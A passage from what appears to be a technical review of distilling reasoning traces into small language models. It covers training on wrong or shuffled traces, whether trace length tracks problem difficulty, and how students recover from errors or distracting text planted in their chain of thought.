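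Li and colleagues also ran a comparison close to the one missing from Lippmann and Yang's design. They trained the same student on short worked solutions to maths problems, without the exploring and backtracking. After this training, its MATH500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%, and its AIME score from 16.7% to 13.3%. Training on long traces that ended in a wrong answer, by contrast, improved the student's performance.

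### Wrong steps with a right final answer

Bhambri and colleagues reversed Lippmann and Yang's design by keeping every final answer correct and making the steps wrong. Each trace gives a category and then a fact, like the employer example in the previous section. A program built the traces from the dataset's annotations, without a larger model as teacher. For the incorrect version, it picked a wrong category and a wrong fact.

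The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 3,798 questions from CoTemp QA and tested the models on 950. Some questions have more than one right answer. Precision is the share of a student's answers that are right, recall is the share of all the right answers that the student gives, and F1 combines the two. All figures except length are percentages.

| Student and training | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall | Category right | Fact right | Trace length (tokens) |
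|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no training | 6.4 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 10.1 | – | – | – |
| Qwen, answers only | 60.3 | 74.9 | 82.2 | 71.3 | – | – | – |
| Qwen, correct traces | 52.9 | 70.6 | 79.5 | 66.3 | 47.1 | 79.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen, incorrect traces | 63.9 | 76.5 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 20.4 | 56.9 | 34.2 |
| Llama, no training | 7.5 | 13.8 | 17.6 | 12.2 | – | – | – |
| Llama, answers only | 44.7 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 56.6 | – | – | – |
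| Llama, correct traces | 39.6 | 56.8 | 65.8 | 52.5 | 39.1 | 79.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama, incorrect traces | 45.6 | 61.2 | 69.7 | 57.2 | 18.8 | 73.6 | 40.3 |

Students trained on incorrect traces scored higher than those trained on correct ones, by 11 points for Qwen and 6 for Llama. But training on correct traces lowered accuracy compared with training on answers alone, by 7 points for Qwen and 5 for Llama. Because the correct traces gave no benefit on this dataset, the experiment can't show whether wrong content destroys the benefit of traces. The result is therefore not strong evidence against the view that students learn from content.

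The template may be the cause, because it requires the student to name the relation between two events in its first sentence, before writing anything about their dates. The trace contains two conclusions but not the comparisons that lead to them, so it gives the student little it can use.

The "Fact right" column also shows something odd, which is that students trained only on wrong facts still quoted the right one for 57% and 74% of questions. If the figures are accurate, these students did not fully learn to quote wrong facts, and correctly recalled facts may have supported many of their answers. A lenient rule for matching facts could also explain the figures.

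The CoTemp pattern doesn't hold on the other two datasets, MARCO and bAbI. MARCO consists of questions people typed into Bing, with web passages for answering them. bAbI consists of simple artificial stories that test skills such as counting and deduction. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | MARCO, Qwen | MARCO, Llama | bAbI, Qwen | bAbI, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 12.8 |
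| Answers only | 3.4 | 33.4 | 97.9 | 96.5 |
| Correct traces | 26.3 | 33.7 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Incorrect traces | 20.3 | 28.9 | 95.2 | 86.2 |

Across the three datasets, correct traces gave better results than incorrect ones in three of the six comparisons and worse results in the other three. Traces produced a large gain only for Qwen on MARCO, where the gain from incorrect traces was about three quarters of the gain from correct ones. But Llama reached 33.4% on the same data when trained on answers alone, so Qwen's 3.4% in that condition may reflect a fault in the training run rather than a need for traces.

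### What the 28% figure counts

Bhambri and colleagues report in their abstract that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test-set problems. On their project page, they shorten this to correct traces giving correct answers "only 28% of the time", which is wrong because the 28% is a share of all test-set problems, not just those with correct traces.

The number fits the Qwen student trained on correct CoTemp traces. The percentages in the paper's error analysis imply roughly these counts for its 950 test questions:

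| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 261 | 195 | 456 |
| At least one step wrong | 249 | 245 | 494 |

The trace and the answer were both right on 261 of the 950 questions, or about 28%. This share could not have exceeded 48%, because only 456 traces were fully right. The answer was right 57% of the time when the trace was right and 50% of the time when the trace was wrong. For the Llama student, these rates were 48% and 41%.

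So answers were right slightly more often when the traces were right. Bhambri and colleagues describe the correctness of traces and answers as statistically independent, based on chi-squared tests of the students trained on incorrect traces. Those tests gave values of 0.34 and 2.93, below the usual threshold of 3.841. The same test gives about 4.5 on the counts above and about 4.2 for the Llama student, so both students trained on correct traces show a weak link that just passes the threshold.

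A weak link between trace and answer is still surprising, because a correct trace quotes the fact that contains the answer. In 195 cases the Qwen student wrote out that fact and then got the answer wrong. Some of these answers were partly right, as the gap between its accuracy (53%) and its F1 (71%) suggests. Nearly half of the student's right answers followed a faulty trace. Many of those faults were probably wrong categories, since it got the category right far less often than the fact. Even so, a user who assumed that a right answer meant a sound trace would often have been mistaken.

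### The most useful traces were the hardest to read

The same group also compared the template with richer traces in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025). They trained four students of 1 to 8 billion parameters on R1's traces for CoTemp questions, on summaries of those traces, on explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, and on the template. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B. The template traces gave the lowest accuracy, whether they were correct or incorrect.

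They then showed the traces to 100 people recruited online. Each person rated only one kind of trace, with 25 people per kind, on five questions with a scale from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion, people gave the correct template traces 4.86, the summaries 4.53, the explanations 4.29 and R1's traces 3.31. They also rated R1's traces the most mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.31 for the template. The differences between R1's traces and the template were statistically significant on every measure.

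The study measures how easily people can follow a trace, not whether it is true or faithful. Length alone might explain much of the result, since R1 wrote a long paragraph where the template has two sentences.

Bhambri and colleagues' own examples count against their inference that the traces that help a model most need not have meaningful structure. One question asks who else employed a woman named Stine Bosse while she worked for the company TDC. R1's trace goes through the other employers one at a time and compares their dates with hers at TDC. This comparison is tedious to read, but the question requires it, and the template leaves it out. R1's traces may train better students because they contain more relevant content.

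### Abilities the student already had

Most of these results are consistent with students learning little new from the traces, right or wrong. Before training on the traces, a student may already be able to solve many problems, but unreliably, and training on long traces may get it to use that ability more often. Gudibande and colleagues took a similar view of chat models in 2023.

Suppose that a student solves a certain problem in 10% of its attempts. If it makes N independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

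1 − (1 − 0.1)^N,

which is 57% for N = 8. A student that learns to try several approaches within one trace, and to recognise the one that works, could make a large gain without learning a single new step. A trace that ends in the wrong answer can teach the habit of trying again almost as well as one that ends in the right answer. A shuffled trace can't, because its attempts no longer respond to anything.

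Li and colleagues tested part of this by sampling the base student repeatedly on OlympiadBench and using the answer key to pick a correct response whenever there was one. One response from the trained student was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 from the base student. Llama-3.1-8B, which stayed below 10% even with eight attempts, improved only slightly from the same training. They also found that adjusting fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well as adjusting all of them. This suggests that the training made a modest change, though a small update can also add a new skill.

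Lippmann and Yang's scores also suggest that the students didn't simply copy their skill from the teacher. With the style prompt, GPT-4o solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems (16.7%). The Ministral student trained on its traces solved 10, and the Qwen student solved 14. A filter had removed GPT-4o's failures, so the training traces were better than its average, but GPT-4o had still written all of them.

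The main weakness of this explanation is that it relies on an answer key to pick the correct one of the base student's 16 attempts, while the trained student has to select an answer without one. Judging which attempt to trust is a substantial part of reasoning, and training may have improved that ability. A later section covers experiments on whether distillation also lets students solve problems that their base models could not.

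If the explanation is right, a student that improves after training on wrong traces didn't get the steps from those traces, and the improvement doesn't show whether the student can carry them out.

### Errors in training and steps at test time

Each of these experiments left something intact. The next table shows what that was and how much of the gain from training on correct traces remained.

| Experiment | Wrong | Still right | Gain kept |
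|---|---|---|---|
| Lippmann and Yang, wrong answers | Final answer | The steps before it | 41–52% (MATH500) |
| Li and colleagues, wrong answers | Final answer and the errors that led to it | Other steps, order | 67% |
| Li and colleagues, 70% of digits | Most digits | Words, order, other digits | 55% |
| Li and colleagues, shuffled steps | Order | Each step, the final write-up | None |
| Bhambri and colleagues, CoTemp | Category and fact | Final answer | No gain to keep |

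Because the answers in Bhambri and colleagues' data were right, a student could learn to go directly from question to answer and treat the sentences in between as filler. Students trained on answers alone did better than those trained on correct traces, which shows that this route was available. Lippmann and Yang's students had no such shortcut because their training answers were wrong, so whatever they gained had to come from the traces.

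A student that tolerates errors in its training traces may still rely on its own steps when it answers. Every trace in Lippmann and Yang's altered set ended in a wrong answer, yet the Qwen student trained on them answered 80.2% of MATH500 correctly, so it evidently didn't reproduce the errors it was trained on. The steps it wrote on the test may have been sound, and its answers may have depended on them. To test whether they did, a researcher would have to alter the student's own trace while it is working and see whether the answer changes.

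The claim that content doesn't matter is therefore too strong. It holds for two-sentence traces on CoTemp, which didn't help even when correct. In the maths experiments, correct traces gave the best average results, and order mattered more than any reflection word. The evidence still supports a narrower claim about training data, that a long trace can improve a student even if it contains mistakes or ends in the wrong answer. It also still supports the finding that small students often reach right answers after faulty traces, because that finding comes from checking their steps directly rather than inferring it from how they were trained.

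## Whether students think longer about harder problems

People usually take longer to work out 47 × 68 than 4 + 3. A student model that works problems out should also write more when a problem needs more steps, while one that only imitates long traces may write long traces even for easy problems. Trace length is easy to measure, so researchers can test this without judging whether any step is correct.

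### Tokens and reaction times

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models the same problems. They timed the people but counted tokens for the models, because a model's time in seconds depends mostly on its hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). The models wrote longer traces on problems that took people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89, depending on the task.

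Those models had learned to reason through RL. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues made the same comparison for distilled students. The first idiom in the title is about someone who tries to copy the walk of the people of Handan and forgets his own. The second describes a student who surpasses the teacher, like a dye that is bluer than the indigo plant it comes from.

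They tested DeepSeek-R1, its six distilled students, and each student's instruction-tuned counterpart of the same family and size. They also included DeepSeek-V3, a general model that does not write a separate reasoning trace. For R1 and the students, they counted the tokens in the trace. For the counterparts, they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt and counted the whole response. The human times came from de Varda and colleagues. The table shows the six task sets, with average accuracy in per cent.

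| Task set | Problems | People | Counterparts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | 60 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 | 83.9 | 96.4 |
| Consistency of statements | 20 | 84 | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| Relations (if A is above B …) | 84 | 310 | 78.7 | 87.2 |
| Intuitive judgements of cause | 144 | 58 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| Average | | | 85.7 | 90.0 |

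The alignment score for a model on one task set is

r = Corr(log C_i, log T_i)

where C_i is the number of tokens the model writes on problem i and T_i is the human reaction time. A score of 1 means that the two logarithms rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Averaged over the task sets, R1 scored 0.64, DeepSeek-V3 0.56, the counterparts 0.53 and the students 0.34.

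Hu and colleagues also compared the models with each other. They standardised the log token counts within each task set and correlated one model's pattern with another's. The students' patterns correlated with R1's at 0.32 and the counterparts' at 0.39. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the students came no closer to R1 than models that never trained on its traces. This comparison doesn't involve human times, so it would hold even if those turned out to be a poor standard.

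### How the average can match while the allocation fails

On average, the students wrote about as much as R1. Four invented problems show how this is compatible with a low alignment score.

| Problem | Human time (s) | Teacher's tokens | Counterpart's tokens | Student's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 80 | 800 |
| 2 | 4 | 400 | 160 | 600 |
| 3 | 8 | 800 | 320 | 900 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,600 | 640 | 700 |
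| Average | 7.5 | 750 | 300 | 750 |
| Alignment score | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On average, the student writes exactly as much as the teacher, but it writes four times as much on the easiest problem and less than half as much on the hardest.

Hu and colleagues explain the real students' low scores by what they call a "Linear Inflation Law". In their account, distillation multiplies the length of a model's output by a fixed factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem is. This can't be the explanation, because multiplying every length by the same factor k leaves the alignment score unchanged:

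log(k × C_i) = log k + log C_i

A correlation doesn't change when every value is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same constant added to it. In the invented table, multiplying the counterpart's tokens by 2.5 gives exactly the teacher's column, which has an alignment score of 1. The student also writes 2.5 times as much as the counterpart on average, but its score is 0. If the real students had made every response 2.44 times as long, they would have scored 0.53 like their counterparts, so their lengths must have grown by different factors on different problems.

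The 2.44 is the slope of a line fitted to average tokens divided by accuracy, or tokens per correct answer, rather than a ratio of lengths. Since the students were more accurate, their responses must have lengthened by somewhat more than that. If accuracy had risen everywhere from 85.7% to 90.0%, a factor of 2.44 per correct answer would mean a factor of about 2.56 in length. The figure is a useful estimate of how many more tokens the students use for each correct answer, but it is little help in judging how a student divides its effort among problems.

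### More accurate with less human-like effort

All six students had higher average accuracy than their counterparts. Accuracy rose most for the smallest student, from 69.3% to 77.7%, and least for the 70-billion-parameter student, from 95.3% to 96.4%. These gains came even though the students' trace lengths followed human times less closely.

That is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the imitation view. A student that writes 300 tokens about every sum and gets 98% of them right wastes computing time, but it can do the sums. Tasks this easy give little reason to write more about one problem than another, so a low alignment score is mainly evidence of inefficiency. But the students often got the intuitive judgements wrong, and three of the six scored below their counterparts. Extra text that doesn't improve accuracy on difficult questions is closer to what we would expect from surface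 imitation.

The accuracy gain doesn't prove the opposite view either. It was concentrated in syllogisms and relations, where writing out the cases at length may be enough to prevent slips, even if the student can't distinguish the problems that need it.

### How firm the drop in alignment is

The average gives each task set equal weight, so 20 consistency problems count as much as 144 intuitive ones. With 20 problems, a correlation of 0.34 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.68, which includes the averages of both the counterparts and R1. With 144 problems, the interval is 0.19 to 0.48. Testing six students reduces this uncertainty less than it might seem, because all six answered the same 20 problems and Hu and colleagues compared them all with the same human times. Treating all 36 student scores (six models on six task sets) as independent gives about the p-value of 0.011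 that they report for the gap between students and counterparts.

The choice of counterparts matters more. Hu and colleagues call them the students' "pre-distillation baselines" and conclude that distillation overwrote the students' efficient habits. But only the 70B student started from an instruction-tuned model, as the first section's table of starting checkpoints shows, so only its pair is a clean before-and-after comparison. The other five students never had the habits they are supposed to have lost. For them, the experiment compares two models trained in different ways from the same starting model or closely related ones. Hu and colleagues chose instruction-tuned counterparts so that a difference in following instructions would not look like a difference in reasoning. That is a sensible reason, but the comparison can't show that distillation removed habits from those five students.

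Hu and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, so that each model always chose its most likely next token, although the usage notes for *DeepSeek-R1* and its students recommend 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent endless repetition and incoherent output. The notes also advise averaging several runs. A student that loops on an easy problem, as one did in the failed translation described earlier, can produce thousands of tokens unrelated to the problem's difficulty. A few such traces would considerably lower a correlation over 20 or 32 problems. Endless loops can't explain much of the arithmetic result, because they rarely reach an answer and the students got nearly all the answers right, but shorter repetition could still have added noise.

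I would expect the drop to shrink under better settings and with the proper starting checkpoints, but not necessarily to vanish.

### Human time as a standard of difficulty

Reaction time includes reading time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which tested how people and models choose between explanations, found that question length alone correlated with human reaction time at 0.67. It therefore removed the effect of question length from both human times and token counts before comparing them. Hu and colleagues' score has no such correction, so a model could score higher on alignment just by restating long questions at length.

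Problems that are hard for people may be easy for a model, and vice versa. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) measured difficulty by how many people got a problem wrong instead of by time, and found that R1 wrote longer traces on the harder problems. For a small student, the most relevant measure is probably its own failure rate over repeated attempts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes longer traces on the problems it tends to get wrong is allocating its tokens well, even if people find those problems easy.

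R1 does not always think longer about harder problems. It wrote about 300 more tokens when asked to square a number than when asked to add first and then square, according to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*. A student that copied R1 perfectly would also write more for the easier problem.

A long trace can also mean that a model is stuck. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On puzzles with coloured grids, people spent longer on attempts that succeeded, whereas the models wrote longer traces when they failed. The pattern was less clear on relational problems, where the models made only five to eight errors each. The models included R1 but none of its students. These results show that a model can take longest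 on the same problems as people and still, unlike them, spend longer on the attempts it fails. A later section covers wrong traces and model size.

A more direct test changes one feature of a problem and doesn't compare models with people. Hu and Wang (2026), two of the researchers behind the distillation study, ran this test in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* on OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which learned to reason through RL. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without a carry, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. These are really 16 comparisons, each run at three effort settings, and the settings hardly changed the length of the arithmetic traces. Even so, the result is good evidence that trace length in these models depends on the structure of a problem. Running the same test on the R1 students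 and their true starting checkpoints would avoid most of the difficulties with the alignment score.

### Comparing the order of steps

Length is a crude measure, since two traces of 500 tokens can contain very different steps. Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025), in *Cognitive Flow*, looked at which kinds of steps follow which. They used 748 multiple-choice mathematics questions at elementary, high-school and college level, and compared R1 with its 70B, 32B and 14B students. As a control, they added QwQ-32B, which has the same size and architecture as the 32B student but learned to reason through RL.

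Their program split each trace into steps at the blank lines. DeepSeek-V3 read 1,000 of R1's steps for each level and drew up a list of step types, such as calculation and verification. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, then gave every step one label. In R1's trace for a question about a worker who makes 22 parts in 7 hours, the ten labels reduce to this sequence once neighbouring steps with the same label are merged:

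> Start → interpretation → calculation → comparison → equation solving → calculation → verification → End

Calculation occurs twice here, followed once by comparison and once by verification, so each of those transitions gets a probability of 0.5. Doing this for all of a model's traces gives a transition matrix, with a row for each type of step and a column for each type that can follow it.

Matos and colleagues compared each row of the teacher's matrix, p, with the same row of the student's, q, in two ways. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two rows have the same proportions. Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ:

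D = Σ p_j log(p_j / q_j)

Here is an invented row for what follows a calculation, with two invented students.

| Next step | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.600 |
| Equation solving | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.399 |
| End | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Cosine similarity to teacher | | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Divergence from teacher | | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Student A checks its calculations much less often than the teacher, which lowers the cosine. Student B has nearly the same proportions as the teacher but almost never stops straight after a calculation. That transition alone adds more than 1 to its divergence, and the other two terms are negative, which brings the total down to 0.88. The divergence is thus very sensitive to steps that a student almost never takes, so a high value does not necessarily mean that the whole pattern is different.

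The real scores follow, with cosine similarity first and divergence second.

| Level | 70B student | 32B student | 14B student | QwQ-32B (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 0.829 / 1.615 | 0.804 / 1.827 | 0.819 / 1.356 | 0.956 / 0.268 |
| High school | 0.959 / 0.065 | 0.958 / 0.080 | 0.942 / 0.109 | 0.958 / 0.074 |
| College | 0.954 / 0.423 | 0.944 / 0.783 | 0.928 / 0.293 | 0.956 / 0.260 |

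On the high-school questions, the control model, which was not distilled from R1, was about as close to R1 as R1's students were. Matos and colleagues take the students' scores as evidence that distillation transfers the teacher's way of reasoning, but the similarity may just reflect how any competent reasoning model handles such questions.

The elementary scores are more informative because both measures separate all three students from the control. The students also used about 20% fewer tokens for verification than R1. Matos and colleagues conclude that the students learned R1's sophisticated methods but not a flexible style that also suits simple problems, and that RL produces such a style more reliably.

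The temperature settings might also explain the result. Matos and colleagues ran the students at 0 and QwQ-32B at 0.6. They also requested 0 for R1 through DeepSeek's own service, but DeepSeek's guide to that service states that the temperature setting has no effect on its reasoning model. R1 may therefore have chosen its tokens partly at random, as QwQ-32B did, which could be why the two resembled each other. But this would not explain why the students matched R1 so well on high-school questions at the same settings. Skipped reasoning traces could explain a difference specific to easy questions. The usage notes for *DeepSeek-R1* warn that models in the series sometimes skip the trace, and recommend forcing them to open one. If the students skipped or cut short their traces on elementary questions, their transitions would have been quite different.

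Compression is a less likely cause, because the 32B student and the control both ran with their parameters rounded to 4 bits and only the student diverged. Loops affected the control more than the students. Matos and colleagues dropped 28 high-school and 11 college questions for the control after repeated failures, but they report no such failures at elementary level.

The labels seem fairly reliable, since one of the researchers labelled 150 steps by hand and agreed with Gemma at a κ of 0.836. But they are coarse. In the trace about the worker, R1 solves the problem a third way and remarks that all the methods agree. Most people would call that a check, but the step is labelled as calculation. Some of the verification that seems to be missing from the students' traces could also have been labelled as something else.

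It is also unclear whether the students should have checked more. Hu and colleagues fault students for using tokens without regard to difficulty, and by that standard, checking less on elementary arithmetic could be sensible. That depends on how often the students' first attempts were wrong and how often a check would have caught the mistake. Matos and colleagues deliberately left correctness out of their comparison, so their scores can't settle this, but a trace that contains a known mistake can.

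## Consistency checks: altered questions and planted errors

In a consistency check, researchers change one thing in a question or a trace and compare the model's response with the one the change calls for. Because they choose the change, they know the right response in advance.

In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. In the first kind of check, researchers rewrite such a question without making it harder.

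| Change to the question | Right answer | What an imitator might answer |
|---|---|---|
| The ducks become hens | $18 | $18 |
| 20 eggs instead of 16 | $26 | $18, the familiar answer |
| An added remark that 2 of the eggs are brown | $18 | $14, after subtracting the 2 |

A model that works out the answer should get all three right, apart from the odd slip.

The second kind of check plants an error in a half-finished trace and leaves the question unchanged. Suppose the student has to continue a trace that ends with "3 + 4 = 6, so she uses 6 eggs." A student that checks its steps would correct the 6 to 7 and answer $18. One that calculates without checking would subtract 6 from 16 and answer $20, which is wrong but shows that its answer depends on the trace. An imitator might write "Let me double-check" and then repeat that 3 + 4 is 6. It might also answer $18 without ever correcting the error,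 because it got the answer some other way.

### Altered questions

The best-known test of the first kind is GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into templates whose details can be changed. According to the summary in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), accuracy varied widely between versions of the same problems and dropped sharply when the question contained an irrelevant clause. The "hard" versions in MATH-Perturb test more than consistency, because they need a different solution method and may simply be more difficult. They lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini by 16.49%.

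Such results show that language models can be brittle, but not that distillation makes them so. That would take the same test on the base student and a comparison of the two drops:

(student's original score − altered score) − (base's original score − altered score)

If the student falls from 80% to 70% and the base from 50% to 40%, the difference between the two drops is zero, so distillation has neither added nor removed brittleness.

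In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from this brittleness but altered the training examples instead of the test questions. They asked whether small models gain from fine-tuning mainly because they learn a format (a step-by-step solution with a boxed answer) or learn to reason. They also asked whether better teachers, more data or a different student would change the result.

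They separated format from reasoning by using so few examples that the student could hardly learn any mathematics from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten solutions per benchmark, written by the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and then on ten corrupted ones. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Ten training examples | Average score (%) | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
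| None (base student) | 37.8 | – |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 62.6 | 94% |
| Steps out of order | 52.4 | 56% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 | 53% |
| Steps and solution that don't match | 46.7 | 34% |
| Answers only | 8.3 | None |

Training on ten correct solutions raised the student's average score by 26 points, and other random sets of ten did about as well. Ten examples are too few to teach the mathematics behind five benchmarks, so most of this gain must have come from abilities the student already had. One of the base scores is doubtful, though, because the paper gives the base student's result on College Math as 21.6 in one table and 37.5 in another. The higher figure would reduce the gain on that benchmark from 26 points to 10.

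"Format" may not be the right name for what the student learned. The examples with mismatched steps and solutions kept the layout but produced only a third of the gain, and on MATH500 they left the student below its base model (48.4 against 54.2). The student trained on bare answers learned to skip the steps and scored only 8.3, so the written steps did help it solve problems. A student that writes correct steps on new problems, and needs them to reach the answer, fits the working definition of genuine reasoning, even if it acquired the skill before distillation.

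Yang, Huang and colleagues took ten examples from each of six teachers, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to DeepSeek-R1, and found that stronger teachers did not reliably produce better students. R1 did poorly as a source, which they attribute to traces too long and wordy for a small model to learn from with so few examples. That explanation is plausible, but results from ten examples are weak evidence about students trained on 800,000 samples.

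More data from the original teacher didn't help either. The student's average on four benchmarks peaked at 65.3 with ten examples from each part of the training set, and stayed at or below 64.2 with larger amounts, up to 2,500. Yang, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that more examples soon stop helping a model learn a format. But the teacher itself averaged 66.8 on the same benchmarks, so the student had almost nothing left to learn from it.

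The result also depends on the student model. On a slightly larger set of benchmarks, ten examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 3.6 to 11.2 and DeepSeek-Math-7B's from 9.9 to 10.2, while the instruction-tuned versions of these models scored 38.9 and 37.8. The instruction-tuned versions' fuller training may have taught them to reason, or the models may just have needed more than ten examples to learn the format.

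### A wrong step in the model's own trace

Planted errors test how the student behaves while solving a problem. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct traces from nine reasoning models and cut them at five points, from 10% to 90% of their length. They changed the text at the cut and had the model that wrote the trace continue it eight times. Some changes were harmless, such as a paraphrase of everything written so far. Others inserted noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The misleading changes inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening sentence of a trace on an unrelated topic.

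Most models nearly always recovered from errors. On logic puzzles with a wrong step planted 30% of the way in, the R1 students with 7 billion parameters or more reached the right answer in 94.2% to 98.9% of attempts. The 1.5-billion-parameter student did so in 63.4%. The planted error may not explain all of this shortfall. The test used only problems that every model had solved, but a weak model solves some problems by luck and would miss them on a second try even without a planted error.

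Recovery depended far more on the model that continued the trace than on the one that started it. When von Recum and colleagues had a different model continue after the change, QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of the smallest student's traces. The smallest student recovered on 67.1% of QwQ-32B's traces, only slightly more than the 65.3% it managed on its own traces.

The study also gives some evidence that words like "Wait" contribute to the reasoning in a trace. Sentences expressing doubt normally made up about 15% of the text, and their share rose sharply after noise or a misleading step. Paraphrasing removed many of these expressions, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, although a judge model found that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases it checked had the same content as the original.

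Appending "Wait" after a change to the trace improved recovery on the logic puzzles, usually by a few points, but by 20.5 points when the change was an unrelated sentence early in the trace. Li, Cao and colleagues found that a student keeps about two thirds of its gain when its training traces contain no words like "Wait". The two results are compatible because a student can learn to solve problems without these words, but one that has learned to write them may need them to start a correction.

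### A passage about a different problem

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with a longer distraction. They took the beginning of a model's trace for a problem it could solve and added the first fifth of a trace the same model had written for another question. The added text need not contain any false statements, but the model has to abandon it and return to the original question.

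The 15 models recovered in 74.9% of cases on average on maths problems that they all solved every time without interference. On coding problems the figure was 59.1%. Benchmark scores predicted recovery poorly. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest maths average, 82.6%, but recovered in only 33.4% of cases, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered in 98.4%.

The distraction did the most harm when it came at the very start, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, the average recovery rate rose above 83.5% for every model except AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B.

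The results are worse still when the whole beginning of the trace is foreign. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, opened the traces of five R1 students, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with one of four kinds of text:

- rambling with no content
- a thought about an unrelated question
- a thought about a slightly changed version of the question
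- a failed attempt at the right question, written by the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student

When asked directly whether such a text was useful, the students usually recognised the first three kinds as unhelpful but often accepted the failed attempts. But when the same texts appeared at the start of their own traces, accuracy fell for every kind, by up to 92% of its original level.

Larger students did not do better. When their reasoning opened with only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the 7B student scored about 1.3 times as high as the 70B one. Of the 66 maths problems that at least one of the 7B and 32B students solved after such an opening, the 7B student solved 63 and the 32B student solved 17.

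Yang, Lee and colleagues also read 60 of the 70B student's traces. In the 30 successes, the student noticed 16 times that it was working on the wrong question, solved the right question only in the response after the trace nine times, and was right by chance five times. In 28 of the 30 failures, it carried on with the wrong problem. In 29 of the failures, it went back over a step of that problem at least once. This checking may have been real, but the student never compared the problem it was solving with the one in the prompt.

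The next table compares results from the two kinds of test for the models that appear in both. The wrong-step figures come from von Recum and colleagues' logic puzzles, and the last column comes from Li and Goyal's maths problems.

| Model | Right after one wrong step (%) | Right after five wrong steps (%) | Recovers from a passage about another problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 45.6 | 60.6 |
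| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 84.9 | 73.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0 | 88.1 | 81.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9 | 94.7 | 69.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 | 79.7 |

The studies planted very different amounts of text, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how robust these models are. After a single bad step, the model still has its own work in context, including its restatement of the question. If a long opening taken from elsewhere replaces that work, the most likely continuation is more text like the opening.

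### What students inherit from a teacher

The 15 models differ in too many ways to show where poor recovery comes from, so Li and Goyal trained their own students. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on traces from three 32-billion-parameter teachers: AM-Thinking, QwQ and Qwen3. They kept only traces that reached the right answer.

The three groups of students ended up with similar benchmark scores. But after 300 training steps, AM-Thinking's students recovered from distractions significantly less often than the others, as their teacher had. Filtering for correct answers had not removed the weakness, and Li and Goyal conclude that it lies in the style of reasoning. A trace can be correct throughout and never show a return to the question after a wrong turn, so a student trained on such traces gets no practice at recovering.

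A student model can still recover more often than its teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on QwQ-32B's traces, recovered in 95.2% of cases in the main test, compared with 79.7% for QwQ-32B.

Li and Goyal then trained AM-Thinking's students further with RL. The students' recovery rates rose by 15.3 to 28.9 points and caught up with those of the other students, while their benchmark scores rose by only 5.4 to 7.6 points. A model of 1.5 billion parameters is therefore evidently large enough to learn this kind of recovery. RL probably helped because, unlike teacher forcing, it has the student continue its own text, including its mistakes.

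### Right answers after an uncorrected error

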